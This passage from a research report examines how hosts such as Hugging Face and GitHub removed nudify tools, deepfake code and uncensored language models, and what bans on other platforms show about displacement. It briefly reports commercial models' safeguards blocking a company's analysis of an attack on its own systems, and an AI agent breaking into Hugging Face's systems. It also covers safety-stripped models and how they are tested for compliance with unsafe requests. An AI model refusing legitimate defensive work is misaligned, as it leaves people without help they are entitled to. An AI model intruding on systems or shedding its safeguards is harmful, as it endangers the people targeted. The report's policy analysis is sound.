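| Recognisable person, such as a celebrity | 3.6% of all requests | 39 | 3.6% |

AI Forensics later said that children were the target in "up to 4.5%" of cases, rather than 6.7%. The later figure appears to be a share of all requests, which would explain most of the gap, because 6.7% of the sexual requests is 4.9% of the total. The remaining difference is about four submissions, which is too large to be rounding. The researchers don't explain it, but they may have reclassified a few doubtful cases.

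The researchers checked a subset of Gemma's labels by hand but published no accuracy rate. Gemma probably made few mistakes separating sexual requests from ordinary ones, because the two tend to be easy to tell apart. Age is harder to label, because the model may have to infer it from a photograph or an ambiguous word such as "girl". The count of about 50 requests involving children is therefore less certain than the 73%.

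The figures also count submissions, not people. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and removing duplicates would not catch the new version. If 200 people each submitted four differently worded sexual requests and 280 people each submitted one ordinary request, 74% of the submissions would be sexual, but only 42% of the people would have made a sexual request. The researchers deliberately collected nothing that could identify users, so they cannot tell how much the two percentages differ in their data.

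Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound because they didn't advertise the decoys for sexual use. It very likely is a lower bound for apps that are advertised that way. It may be too high for well-known general-purpose editors, since a new app with no reputation might mostly attract people other tools have refused. Also, not every fulfilled request would have produced synthetic intimate imagery. Some of the pictures may have been AI-generated, and the researchers say it is unclear how many showed real people.

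The small share of recognisable people contrasts with the celebrity models on Civitai. An image editor needs only one photograph of a person, not a model of them, so deleting every celebrity model from every hub would do little about these requests. Some people who lost such models in 2025 may have switched to image editors. The decoys ran for only one week, more than a year after Civitai's ban, so they can't show whether this happened.

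### Detecting the apps automatically

In August 2026, AI Forensics followed the audit with a prototype that tests from the outside whether apps can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) describe the approach in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*. A program sends an app a picture of a person, checks the result for sexual content, and compares the face in it with the face in the original.

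Comparing faces is necessary because adults can make sexual images with consent, or of people who don't exist. An editor that undresses the figure in a photograph but gives it an invented face has not made a fake nude of the person photographed. Face-recognition software can check whether two faces match by turning each into a list of numbers and calculating how similar the lists are. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the software treats the faces as belonging to the same person.

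Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that any threshold is arbitrary. If it is too high, the program will miss apps that slightly distort the face, and if it is too low, the program will flag apps that produce a different person. Standard nudity detection is also too narrow, because some users of the decoys wanted clothed women in sexual poses. The method can't detect an app that produces a celebrity's face without an uploaded photograph, so the researchers suggest adding celebrity recognition.

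The prototype also answers an objection to the original audit, that nobody can moderate these apps because their developers can write any code they like. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% (about 46) of the 55 most "trending" image-editing apps use the same open-source framework, which lets other programs send requests to almost any app built with it. The other nine or so would need a different kind of test.

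Bouchaud and Faddoul say the system found "multiple" apps capable of undressing people, but they don't report how many apps it tested, how many capable ones it missed or how many it flagged wrongly. Hugging Face would need those figures to decide how to use it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 image editors can make fake nudes, and the system detects 90% of these but also flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 180 apps correctly and 40 wrongly. Staff could easily review 220 apps by hand, but automatic deletion would remove 40 that can't make fake nudes. An app can also change after it passes, so the host would have to repeat the test.

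### What Hugging Face did when told

Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had found in July 2025. By 24 July the company had removed some of them, but several others were still available, including a video model of the same actress that referred to a film she made at 15. Hugging Face had not banned the most prolific uploaders, and a brief search of their accounts turned up many more models for sexual deepfakes. Transformer did not publish how many addresses it had sent or how many models disappeared, so readers cannot calculate a removal rate.

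Eleven months later, in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most of the earlier uploaders still seemed to have accounts, although some or all of their content was gone. The model of the teenage-looking likeness had also disappeared. But Hugging Face still hosted many similar tools, and one user had posted more than a dozen for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including members of Congress. The company did not respond to a request for comment before publication.

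The second article did not test whether the deleted files had come back. The tools that Transformer found in 2026 could be old ones that Hugging Face had overlooked, re-uploads of files it had deleted, or new work, and only re-uploads would show that earlier removals had not lasted. Nobody seems to have published a check for re-uploads. Hugging Face could do one more easily than an outsider. Exact copies of a file have the same digital fingerprint, so the company could compare each upload's fingerprint with those of the files it has deleted.

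AI Forensics also told Hugging Face about its findings before publishing them on 28 July 2026. According to press reports cited in the committee's letter, the company acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said it was technically unable to filter requests or scan images across the whole platform. This is compatible with the prototype's results, because AI Forensics tested apps without monitoring anyone's requests, and a host can do the same.

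Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, sent the letter to Hugging Face's chief executive on 30 July. She asked what review apps went through before becoming public, whether the company had ever tried to filter requests or outputs, and how people could report a tool that had been used to make intimate images of them. She also asked how many tools capable of making such images the company had identified and how many it had removed. Dividing the second number by the first would give a rate of enforcement, which can't be calculated from journalists' examples.

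Hassan set a deadline of 20 August, but Hugging Face does not appear to have replied publicly or announced a policy change since. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the audit to the European Commission, the police's online reporting service and the media regulator. The outcome of that referral is unclear. The company's more recent enforcement looks just as selective. In October it removed one uncensored language model advertised for cyberattacks but left similar ones up, and it did not explain the difference to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

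### The case for relying on reports

Hugging Face's spokeswoman told Transformer in 2025 that its team was "always working on" finding content that broke its guidelines, and asked anyone who knew of such content to report it. This fits the approach in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which calls consent a core value but says the company prefers users and uploaders to settle conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary". The rules also place some of the burden on uploaders, who must reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by an outside service.

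A host has good reasons to wait for reports. No staff could examine 2.9 million models by hand. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says that harmful outputs are getting harder to foresee as models become able to produce more varied content, and that the company weighs the competing interests in each context. Reports can also supply information that scanning a file can't. Whether a picture or a model is abusive often depends on consent, and the person depicted knows whether she gave it. A strict automatic filter would delete some lawful erotic work and some research along with the abuse.

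But judging each case separately can produce inconsistent decisions. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes an earlier case in which Hugging Face deleted several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing but left up models that did essentially the same with President Biden. A co-founder justified one deletion partly by citing the rule against impersonation without consent, which would seem to apply to both men.

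Reports also depend on someone finding the material. A film star's name in a file title is easy to search for, but most requests to the decoy apps involved people who are not public figures. If a stranger uploads a private person's photograph to an image editor and keeps the result, she has no page with her name on it to report. She may never learn that the picture exists, and if she does, she is unlikely to know which app made it. Reporting can work fairly well for models of named people, but it is a poor way to find general editors that will undress anyone.

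By July 2025, Hugging Face had a list of specific models and knew which accounts had posted them, so the difficulty of checking millions of files does not explain what happened that month. Checking the other files in those accounts would have taken little time, and Transformer found more violations there in a brief search. Hugging Face left the accounts open without giving a reason, though it may have had one.

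### Repeating an audit after a removal

Bouchaud and Semenzin measured which tools were available in June 2026 and what people asked the decoys for during one week. They had no earlier measurement for comparison and no removal to study, so their results can't show whether previous takedowns greatly reduced misuse or had no effect.

The audit could still serve as a baseline for assessing the European Union's ban on AI tools for making sexual deepfakes, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Euronews' *UE : l’interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur* (2026). If researchers repeated the test of the nine top-ranked models and only one complied, fake nudes would have become harder to make through the site's most prominent apps. Hugging Face's figures on the apps it had removed or restricted could help show whether this was due to enforcement or to a change in which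 apps were popular. EU law requires online services to publish such moderation data at least once a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

A second round of decoys would be harder to interpret. After a crackdown, sexual requests to them might fall because people had given up or had gone to another site. But requests could also rise if users who had lost their usual app tried every remaining editor, including the decoys. In that case, the rise would be a sign that the removal was working against the app it targeted, at least for a while.

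The roughly 290 ordinary requests from the first round could serve as a control. If their number held steady while sexual requests fell from 789 to 300, a general loss of visitors would not explain the fall. Researchers would need to run decoys on other hosts, before and after the removal, to find out where the missing requests had gone.

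## Case reports on code repositories and uncensored language models

GitHub removed copies of a well-known nudify tool in July 2019, almost six years before Civitai's ban, so this case shows what survives a removal over a longer period. Hugging Face has been making decisions about language models since 2022. Nobody seems to have measured how many people used any of this software before and after the hosts acted. The evidence comes from news reports, the hosts' statements and a few academic studies.

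### DeepNude and its copies

The DeepNude program made a fake nude from a photograph of a clothed woman with one click. It did not work on pictures of men. The BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* gives its price as $50. After the news site Motherboard wrote about it in late June 2019, the developers withdrew it within days, offered refunds and asked people who had a copy not to share it. They also stopped new downloads and activations, according to The Register (2019).

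The developers did not expect the withdrawal to work completely. Thalen quotes them in *GitHub bans copies of ‘DeepNude’ app that undresses women in photos*: "Surely some copies of DeepNude will be shared on the web." The code had already spread when they announced the withdrawal on 27 June, Poynter (2019) reports. By 2 July other programmers were taking the program apart, some to improve it and some to release it as open source, which anyone can read, change and pass on.

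The effect of the withdrawal is hard to separate from the effect of the publicity. The article that embarrassed the developers also made the program known to a large audience, so people might have rushed to copy it even if it had stayed on sale, though many of them could then have bought it instead.

GitHub soon removed several repositories that people had built from DeepNude, according to Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude*, which quotes Motherboard. GitHub had no rule about nudify tools at the time. Gorwa and Veale recount that it acted under its ban on sexually obscene content after users flagged the projects. That rule fit poorly, because a code repository need not contain any nude pictures.

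Alptraum (2019) reported in *The Scariest Thing About DeepNude Wasn’t the Software* that copies were back on GitHub by mid-July 2019. In the autumn of 2023, Gorwa and Veale found that several still appeared to be there. Without upload dates, it is impossible to tell whether these were re-uploads or repositories that GitHub had missed in 2019.

Gorwa and Veale note that the open-source version lacked the original's user interface, so running it required some experience with code. The withdrawal may therefore have stopped some casual users for a while, even though the underlying model survived. But pirated copies of the original program were circulating, and there are no published figures for customers or downloads at any stage. By 2023 a casual user could have gone to a nudify website instead, so the old copies on GitHub probably mattered little to people without technical skills.

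### Forks

People who write software together usually work on separate copies of a project and merge their changes later. On GitHub, a user can copy someone else's public repository to their own account by pressing a button. GitHub calls the copy a fork and records which repository it came from. Most forks are a routine part of programming. A popular project can have thousands of them, and they remain if the owner deletes the original.

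A fork can also survive when GitHub itself removes the original. *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024), written by three members of GitHub's staff, describes the company's practice. Moderators cannot edit or hide individual files, so they have to act on whole repositories. When a copyright owner complains about a repository, GitHub disables its forks only after confirming that they contain the same material. Someone may have forked the project before its owner added the offending file, or may have since deleted the file from the fork.

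GitHub can remove forks in bulk, so whether they survive depends partly on its policy. In November 2026, it processed a copyright complaint from the games company Take-Two about an unofficial attempt to run *Grand Theft Auto VI* on PCs. The complaint covered a network of 3,007 repositories, according to GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026). Copyright law gives GitHub a strong reason to act on such complaints, since a host that follows the notice procedure is protected from liability for what its users upload. By contrast, GitHub was enforcing its own rules when it removed the DeepNude repositories.

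Even a removal on that scale misses some copies. GitHub's record of forks covers only copies made with its fork button. If someone downloads the code and uploads it as a new project, the new repository has no recorded connection to the original. GitHub also cannot remove copies on other sites or private computers. The number of forks is a poor measure of use, too, because many people fork a project and never run it.

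Another reason for caution, according to Tucker and colleagues, is that programs often depend on code in other people's repositories and can break when it disappears. In 2020, GitHub took down youtube-dl, a tool for downloading online videos, after a complaint from the US recording industry. Programmers protested, and GitHub restored the tool after lawyers for a digital rights group explained that it did not bypass copy protection. GitHub now has lawyers and technical staff review every complaint of that type.

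### Face-swap code with lawful uses

General face-swap code is harder to judge than DeepNude because it has many lawful uses. Vice links one open-source program to popular deepfakes of *The Mandalorian* and the rapper Kendrick Lamar, and to a comedy series by the creators of *South Park*. People have used the same kind of code for pornography since r/deepfakes. The code is the same for either use, so a moderator cannot tell from reading it which one its author intended.

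GitHub has tried measures short of removal. In 2018 it appears to have restricted one of the earliest face-swap projects to logged-in users, and it seems to have dropped the restriction in 2019. The project's description said it was not for "inappropriate content", but Gorwa and Veale report that some contributors created anonymous accounts to work on it. This is unusual on GitHub, where programmers normally want credit for popular projects. By autumn 2023, more than 45,000 users had marked the project as a favourite. Comparing downloads with and without the login requirement would have shown whether a small obstacle deters people, but there is no sign that anyone did this.

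The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), a US campaign group, describes a similar compromise over a popular program for running Stable Diffusion. GitHub suspended the program in late 2022 because it provided add-on files that helped users make sexual images of people who appeared to be minors. GitHub restored it in early 2023 after the links to those files were removed, but the group says there is evidence that the banned links persisted.

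### GitHub's 2024 rule

In April 2024, GitHub proposed a rule specifically for deepfake tools. It would ban any project built to make synthetic intimate imagery or disinformation, and any that encouraged people to make them (GitHub, *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*, 2024). GitHub modelled the rule on its policy for hacking tools, which allows code that security researchers need but bans projects being used in active attacks.

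GitHub adopted that policy after an earlier dispute. In 2021 it removed a researcher's demonstration of how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email software, which hackers were already attacking. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. According to Gorwa and Veale, GitHub first drafted a broad ban on tools that support ongoing attacks, then consulted users and narrowed the ban to focus on cases where its own servers deliver the malicious code.

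GitHub gave users a month to comment on its deepfake rule in a public discussion titled *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*. One user asked whether the rule would cover Stable Diffusion, and argued that exempting general-purpose tools would make it largely ineffective because people commonly use such tools to make deepfakes. A GitHub employee replied that the rule would not affect general-purpose tools. Another user asked what would happen if a tool "simply markets itself as something else".

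GitHub's staff predicted that the rule would "significantly limit the availability of tools configured for harm to a mass audience", but they did not claim it would stop people from making deepfakes. Their aim is reasonable, since a program that comes ready for abuse takes less skill to use than one the user has to adapt. GitHub could have tested the prediction by counting such projects before and after the rule, but there appears to be no published count.

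The rule took effect in May 2024. Tucker and colleagues say that GitHub then took down some projects made specifically for intimate images or disinformation and gave other users a chance to change theirs. They don't say how many projects were in either group.

In one case discussed publicly in detail, the developer of a widely used face-swap program wrote that GitHub was going to remove his repository in three days. GitHub replied that it wanted to keep the project public with a few modifications, and offered more time. According to the developer, the support team demanded that he remove links to MrDeepFakes. He objected that the links led only to the site's forum.

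Timmerman and colleagues found that some newcomers reached the MrDeepFakes forum through GitHub. Removing the links would have left the program intact, but fewer newcomers might have found the forum. The site's visitor records could have shown how many people came from GitHub, but the site closed a year later.

The developer also warned that people who work on deepfakes would "go underground", leaving researchers without public tools for training software that detects fakes. He said he would give his new technique only to "VIP customers". This would displace development from public code to private sales. Misuse might fall because fewer people would have the technique, or the technique might go to the people most willing to pay for it. The only evidence so far is the angry developer's own statement, which does not establish that he or anyone else made this move.

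General face-swap software remained easy to find. In August 2024, three months after the rule took effect, a free program that puts a face from a single photograph onto live video briefly topped GitHub's list of trending projects, according to Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub*. The rule exempts general tools, so GitHub had not broken it, but the case supports the objection that a rule based on how developers describe their projects leaves most of the capability available.

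### Early decisions at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had even less guidance when it had to decide about GPT-4chan, the language model that Yannic Kilcher trained in 2022 on posts from a far-right board. It had no content policy for such a case, and its terms of service did little more than prohibit misleading or unlawful content and allow the company to remove anything at its sole discretion. One user defended the model by arguing that "a model is a tool". A graduate student who tried it with harmless tweets reported that it produced a racial slur in one test and a conspiracy theory about Jews in another.

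The company wrote its rules afterwards. Gorwa and Veale describe a first version from August 2022, which made models subject to public discussion but included no principles for judging them. In June 2023 the company replaced it with a list of restricted content that applied to models as well as comments. Staff would also consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

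The GPT-4chan case is weak evidence about whether blocking a model reduces misuse. The misuse that made the model notorious was Kilcher's own, and he had shut down his bot before he published the model. Blocking access may have prevented imitators from using it, but there is no record of how many people wanted to.

Hugging Face's removal of models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing shows that takedowns do not always target misuse. One stated reason was that a model used software whose licence prohibited "religious and political activities", and staff judged the model to be political. Gorwa and Veale point out that it would be considered legitimate satire in many countries. Hugging Face published a partly redacted request for one removal and no request for another, so it is unclear who complained. 404 Media noted that the inconsistent treatment of similar models of President Biden came to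 light weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked its site.

GitHub responded differently to a similar demand. In 2021 a Beijing industry association asked it to remove programs that imitated Xi's speech, which the association said broke Chinese law. GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide, and Gorwa and Veale found many still accessible from Europe. A person who lost a model on Hugging Face could therefore have found a comparable tool on GitHub, but nobody has checked whether anyone did.

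### The number of uncensored language models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) provides the most detailed count of uncensored language models. Using data up to 9 September 2025, Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of Hugging Face repositories for words that suggest a model has lost its safeguards, such as "uncensored". The search found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. Download counts were unavailable for about a tenth of the repositories.

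Uncensored models are a small part of Hugging Face. They made up about 0.4% of its more than 2 million models, and a single popular ordinary language model had 38.4 million downloads. The number of new uncensored models grew fastest in the second half of 2024 and slowed in 2025. Increases tended to follow the release of new open-weight models, which people could then modify.

The 8,608 repositories include multiple versions of the same models. More than half contain files in a format for running models on home computers, and some of the largest accounts specialise in converting other people's models into such formats. One account had 1,593 repositories. If Hugging Face deleted only the original model, converted copies could remain on the site. The search terms also included "roleplay", a word many people use for interactive fiction.

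By July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with any of three labels for missing safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. Sokhansanj had counted about 2,000 more the previous September but used a much longer list of search terms, so the difference is not evidence of a decline.

Five accounts served 60.6% of the recorded downloads, and twenty served 85.8%. Hugging Face could therefore interrupt most of the supply by closing those twenty accounts, at least until someone reposted the files. But one of the leading accounts belongs to someone who also converted many ordinary models, and closing it would remove those for people who had nothing to do with uncensored models.

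There are probably far more downloads than users, partly because someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time. But most users of uncensored models probably need to download them. When Sokhansanj checked a large service that lets customers use models over the internet, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. By contrast, many people use nudify tools through websites.

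Sokhansanj tested whether the models behave as labeled by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the ordinary ones. Sokhansanj used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge the answers, and its compliance ratings matched a human's in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

The gap was widest for requests such as writing a phishing message, where compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. But the five ordinary models still complied with an average of 19.2% of requests, so a person who cannot find an uncensored model can still get some unsafe answers. One of the five complied with 39%, and the other four averaged about 14%. The test measured whether the models answered, not whether their answers would help someone commit a crime.

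### The model that Hugging Face removed in October 2026

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an uncensored version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The uploader had marketed it for offensive cyber operations. The same account still offered several other models that it advertised as unrestricted, including another uncensored version of GLM-5.3. Users had to accept conditions before downloading that version, which the uploader claimed refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker also found other accounts advertising models for cyberattacks.

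The company's policy may partly explain this. It bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards will help with those things if asked, but its maker may not have designed it for them. On that reading, the October model broke the rule because of its stated purpose, and a similar model with a neutral description did not break it. This cannot explain why other models with the same stated purpose stayed up.

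The removal probably had little effect on what people could do, because someone who wanted the deleted model could download another version of GLM-5.3 from the same account. The deleted model may have had extra training that made it better at attacks, but there is no public test of that. The removal could still have helped if fewer people with bad intentions came across a model advertised for their purpose, or if uploaders became more careful about what they promoted. Either effect would be hard to detect after two months.

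### The dispute over uncensored models

People can strip the safety training from open-weight models, and Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of it from a large model for less than $200. Both sides of the dispute accept that determined users can do this, but they disagree about whether ready-made uncensored models give other people abilities they would otherwise lack.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the models are a "natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward distinguishes between a criminal who removes the safeguards and a site that offers the result to everyone. The download figures partly support this view. Accounts that posted uncensored models averaged about 33,000 downloads each, so far more people probably download these models than make them. But it is unknown how many downloaders want to attack anyone, or how many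 would make their own models if the hub removed these ones.

In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, 何 (2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, objects that the possible benefits do not outweigh the risks and that developers lose control of a model once they release it. This loss of control is a stronger argument for caution before release than for removal afterwards, because by then other people have copies.

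Defenders of the models say most users have legitimate reasons. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, describes an uncensored model as "an answering machine" and says demand comes mainly from research. Weidmann has an obvious interest in the question, and no survey of users confirms his claim. Woodward criticizes the hosting but agrees that security professionals can use such models to investigate weaknesses. In the 2024 discussion on GitHub, a user mentioned bias research and fiction with unethical characters as uses, and staff replied that the deepfake rule would not generally prohibit uncensored models.

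In July 2026, after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company tried to use leading commercial models to analyse its records of the attack. Their safeguards blocked the requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), so it used GLM 5.2 instead. This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but weaker evidence for hosting uncensored models, because GLM 5.2 is a general open-weight model and evidently did not block the requests.

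Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He favours a compromise between models that their developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions. Researchers would study ways to customise a model without removing every safeguard. Similarly, a host could require users to identify themselves before downloading an uncensored model. Hugging Face already lets uploaders collect contact details before a download, but does not require them to.

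### Evidence of actual misuse

Most of the evidence for harm from uncensored language models concerns what they could do. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known flaws in web browsers in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed. Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which researchers developed ransomware with help from an uncensored model. One uploader on Hugging Face claims that its model generated working ransomware in tests, but the uploader has a reason to exaggerate.

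None of these examples is a crime committed with an uncensored model from a hub. Such crimes may well have happened, but they would be hard to identify because the attacker runs the model privately, and a phishing message or malicious program does not necessarily show which model wrote it. A sexual deepfake is easier to connect to a type of tool because the picture shows what someone used the tool for.

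Even a confirmed case would not establish that removing the model would have prevented the crime. The attacker might instead have used an ordinary open-weight model, tricked a commercial one or written the program without AI. Investigators would need to know where the attacker got the model and whether the attacker had the skill to manage without it. They could sometimes learn this from seized computers and chat records.

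No study appears to have evaluated a removal of uncensored language models. The October case would have been a reasonable place to start. Hugging Face displays each repository's downloads over the previous month, so an outsider who had recorded them weekly could have compared the account's remaining models with similar models elsewhere on the site. A sudden rise in downloads after the removal would suggest that users had chosen another version. Hugging Face could learn more from its own records, because it can see whether accounts that downloaded the deleted model later downloaded a substitute.

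### Why case reports cannot give a rate

Copies of DeepNude survived its takedown, and even one surviving copy is enough to show that a takedown did not end the supply of a tool. But this case cannot show how often copies survive. Journalists are more likely to write about a banned program that reappears than about one that disappears, and people had more reason to preserve DeepNude than an obscure project. Some of the tools that GitHub removed in 2024 may have vanished almost completely without anyone noticing.

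Published records could reduce this bias. GitHub posts copyright notices, so GeekRadar could report that one of them covered 3,007 repositories. A similar list for the deepfake rule would have to omit names and links so that people couldn't use it to find abusive tools, but it could still give the date of each removal and the number of forks. GitHub could also search later uploads for code it had removed, to measure what share of projects returned to GitHub and how long they took. Estimating the net effect of removals would still require figures for use on GitHub and elsewhere.

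## What bans on other online communities and services show

Nobody seems to have tracked what users of an AI model did after it was removed. Researchers have done this after other online closures, by following accounts over time or by studying people who let a company record their browsing. Some measured activity across several sites, and some counted the harm directly. The closures involved hate forums, a social network, sex advertising and services selling cyberattacks. None involved files like AI models, which limits how far the results apply.

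### Reddit's 2015 bans

In 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. To see whether users took the abuse to other parts of Reddit, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, tracked 22,211 regular contributors to the first forum and 3,347 to the second. They paired each contributor with a user of related forums whose account had a similar age, number of posts and comment score.

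To measure hate speech, the researchers used software to pick out the 100 words most characteristic of each banned forum, then kept only those that people mostly used as hate speech. This left 18 words for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown. After the bans, the gap in how often members and their matched users used these words shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. With the full lists of 100 words, it shrank by 82% and 59%. Among r/fatpeoplehate members, 21% stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matched users.

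Part of the fall in hate speech was automatic, because the figures from before the bans appear to include posts in the banned forums, where these words were most common. Members' use of the words would have dropped steeply even if they had carried on exactly as before in their other forums. The study is therefore better evidence that the abuse did not spread within Reddit than that members became less abusive. The researchers also examined the forums where former members at least doubled their posting (1,201 for r/fatpeoplehate and 275 for r/CoonTown) and found no significant change in hate speech there. One likely reason is that Reddit also banned copies, such as r/fatpeoplehate1, before they could grow.

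Some members of the banned Reddit forums moved to other sites. Chandrasekharan and colleagues concede that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem" and probably had not made the internet as a whole less hateful. They found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate users with identical usernames on Voat, a rival site. That number is equal to about 7% of the forum's regular contributors, though some people who moved will have chosen a new name.

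Posting on Voat gives a similar figure. The data in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) show 180 posts and comments on Voat's version of r/fatpeoplehate in the 90 days before the ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after, or about 520 a day. The original forum had averaged about 7,600 a day in 2015, so Voat replaced roughly 7% of that activity. This is more encouraging than the researchers' conclusion about the ban, although Voat was only one of the places members could have gone.

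Ahmed mainly studied whether people on Voat talked about moving there. After the ban, the share of posts about moving from Reddit fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, but total posting had grown so much that the number of such posts rose from about 7 to about 260. Anyone tracking only the share would have concluded that migration was fading just as people were arriving. Keyword searches also worked badly. Only 20% of the posts that the strictest search flagged were about moving, and it missed 87% of those that were. Studies that use forum posts to look for displacement after a model takedown could easily make the same mistakes.

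### Smaller but more extreme communities

Some banned communities set up their own websites, as r/deepfakes users did with MrDeepFakes. In a 2021 study summarised by Ahmed, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and others looked at two Reddit communities that did this, r/The_Donald and r/incels. Participation fell after the move, but some of what members wrote became more extreme. These communities may not stay smaller. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) reports that the two forums that replaced r/incels grew rapidly.

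A community that moves to a new site can become more extreme on average just because its milder members do not follow. Suppose 900 members each write one abusive post a month and 100 members each write ten. If 800 of the milder members drop out, the average rises from 1.9 abusive posts to 5.5, while the total falls from 1,900 to 1,100. The move does more damage if it also makes the remaining members more abusive, perhaps because nobody on the new site objects to what they write. Both effects raise the community's average, so the average alone cannot distinguish between them.

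### Following Parler's users to other sites

Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network associated with the far right, on 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler returned on another host on 25 February. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, studied the weeks in between with two panels run by the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it record their internet use. The panels covered 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 mobile users, and recorded visits to Parler and ten similar services, including visits by people who read but never posted.

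Total use of these services was higher during the shutdown than before it, but the Capitol attack had also increased interest in them. To allow for this, the researchers compared the change in use among 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with the change among 652 people who had used the other services but barely used Parler. Relative to the second group, Parler users' chance of visiting Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 on phones. Their chance of visiting one of the other services rose by 10.9 points on computers and 15.9 on phones. For all the services together, including Parler, the change was small and not statistically significant.

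The Parler shutdown provides the best evidence of nearly complete displacement, but most of these estimates have a margin of error of about five points either way, so a modest net fall is possible. The measure also counted a five-second visit the same as a five-hour one. Telegram, one of the ten other services, is a general messaging app that people also use to talk to their families. The shutdown lasted only six weeks, during a political crisis that gave Parler's users an unusually strong reason to look for news and company.

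People who lose an account can become very active on a substitute. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studied people who had joined the social network Gettr. On a typical day, 53% of those banned from Twitter were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of similar users who still had Twitter. These figures leave out banned people who never joined Gettr, so they don't measure what share of banned users moved there.

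Parler also tightened its own guidelines, which gives some idea of what a host can achieve without shutting anything down. According to *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023), existing users' posts became less toxic after the change, although those users shared more links to questionable news sources. Some users had left for other fringe sites, where their behaviour may have been worse.

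### Blocks on adult websites

Since 2023, 25 US states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub responded by blocking everyone in most of those states, while some of its largest rivals ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records from about 550,000 US internet users to compare people in states where the block had begun with people in states where it had not. The records include each person's visits to more than 200,000 adult sites, so they can show how much of the time once spent on Pornhub moved to other adult sites.

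People had spent half of their time on the 25 leading sites on those that never restricted access. Of the time spent on the restricted sites, 60% continued because users disguised their location, 20% moved to unrestricted sites, and 20% stopped. These effects were stable over the two months studied. The data cover only adults and exclude private browsing.

A block differs from a takedown because the site still exists, so users can reach it by disguising their location. Blocked users recovered 30 of the 50 hours this way. Of the remaining 20, 10 moved elsewhere and 10 ended. A takedown may push a larger share elsewhere, because the most determined users had already found a way around the block and so are not counted in that split.

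Dividing the gain elsewhere by the loss at the target gives a rough version of the weighted displacement quotient, where −1 means all the activity moved.

| Closure or block | What researchers counted | Loss at the target | Gain elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate | Posts a day, with Voat as the only destination | 7,600 | 520 | −0.07 |
| Adult sites | Hours, out of 50 before the block | 20 | 10 | −0.5 |
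| Parler, on phones | Chance of a daily visit, with ten other services | 17.6 points | 15.9 points | −0.9 |
| Parler, on computers | Chance of a daily visit, with ten other services | 7.4 points | 10.9 points | −1.5 |

The studies differ in the people and sites they cover, and also in what the researchers could observe. The lowest ratio comes from counting posts on a single destination site, and the highest from recording every visit to ten sites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that counting only posts on one or two sites tends to underestimate activity after a ban. The ratio of −0.1 for Civitai's deleted models is probably too close to zero for the same reason, because it is based only on files on Hugging Face.

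### The closure of Backpage

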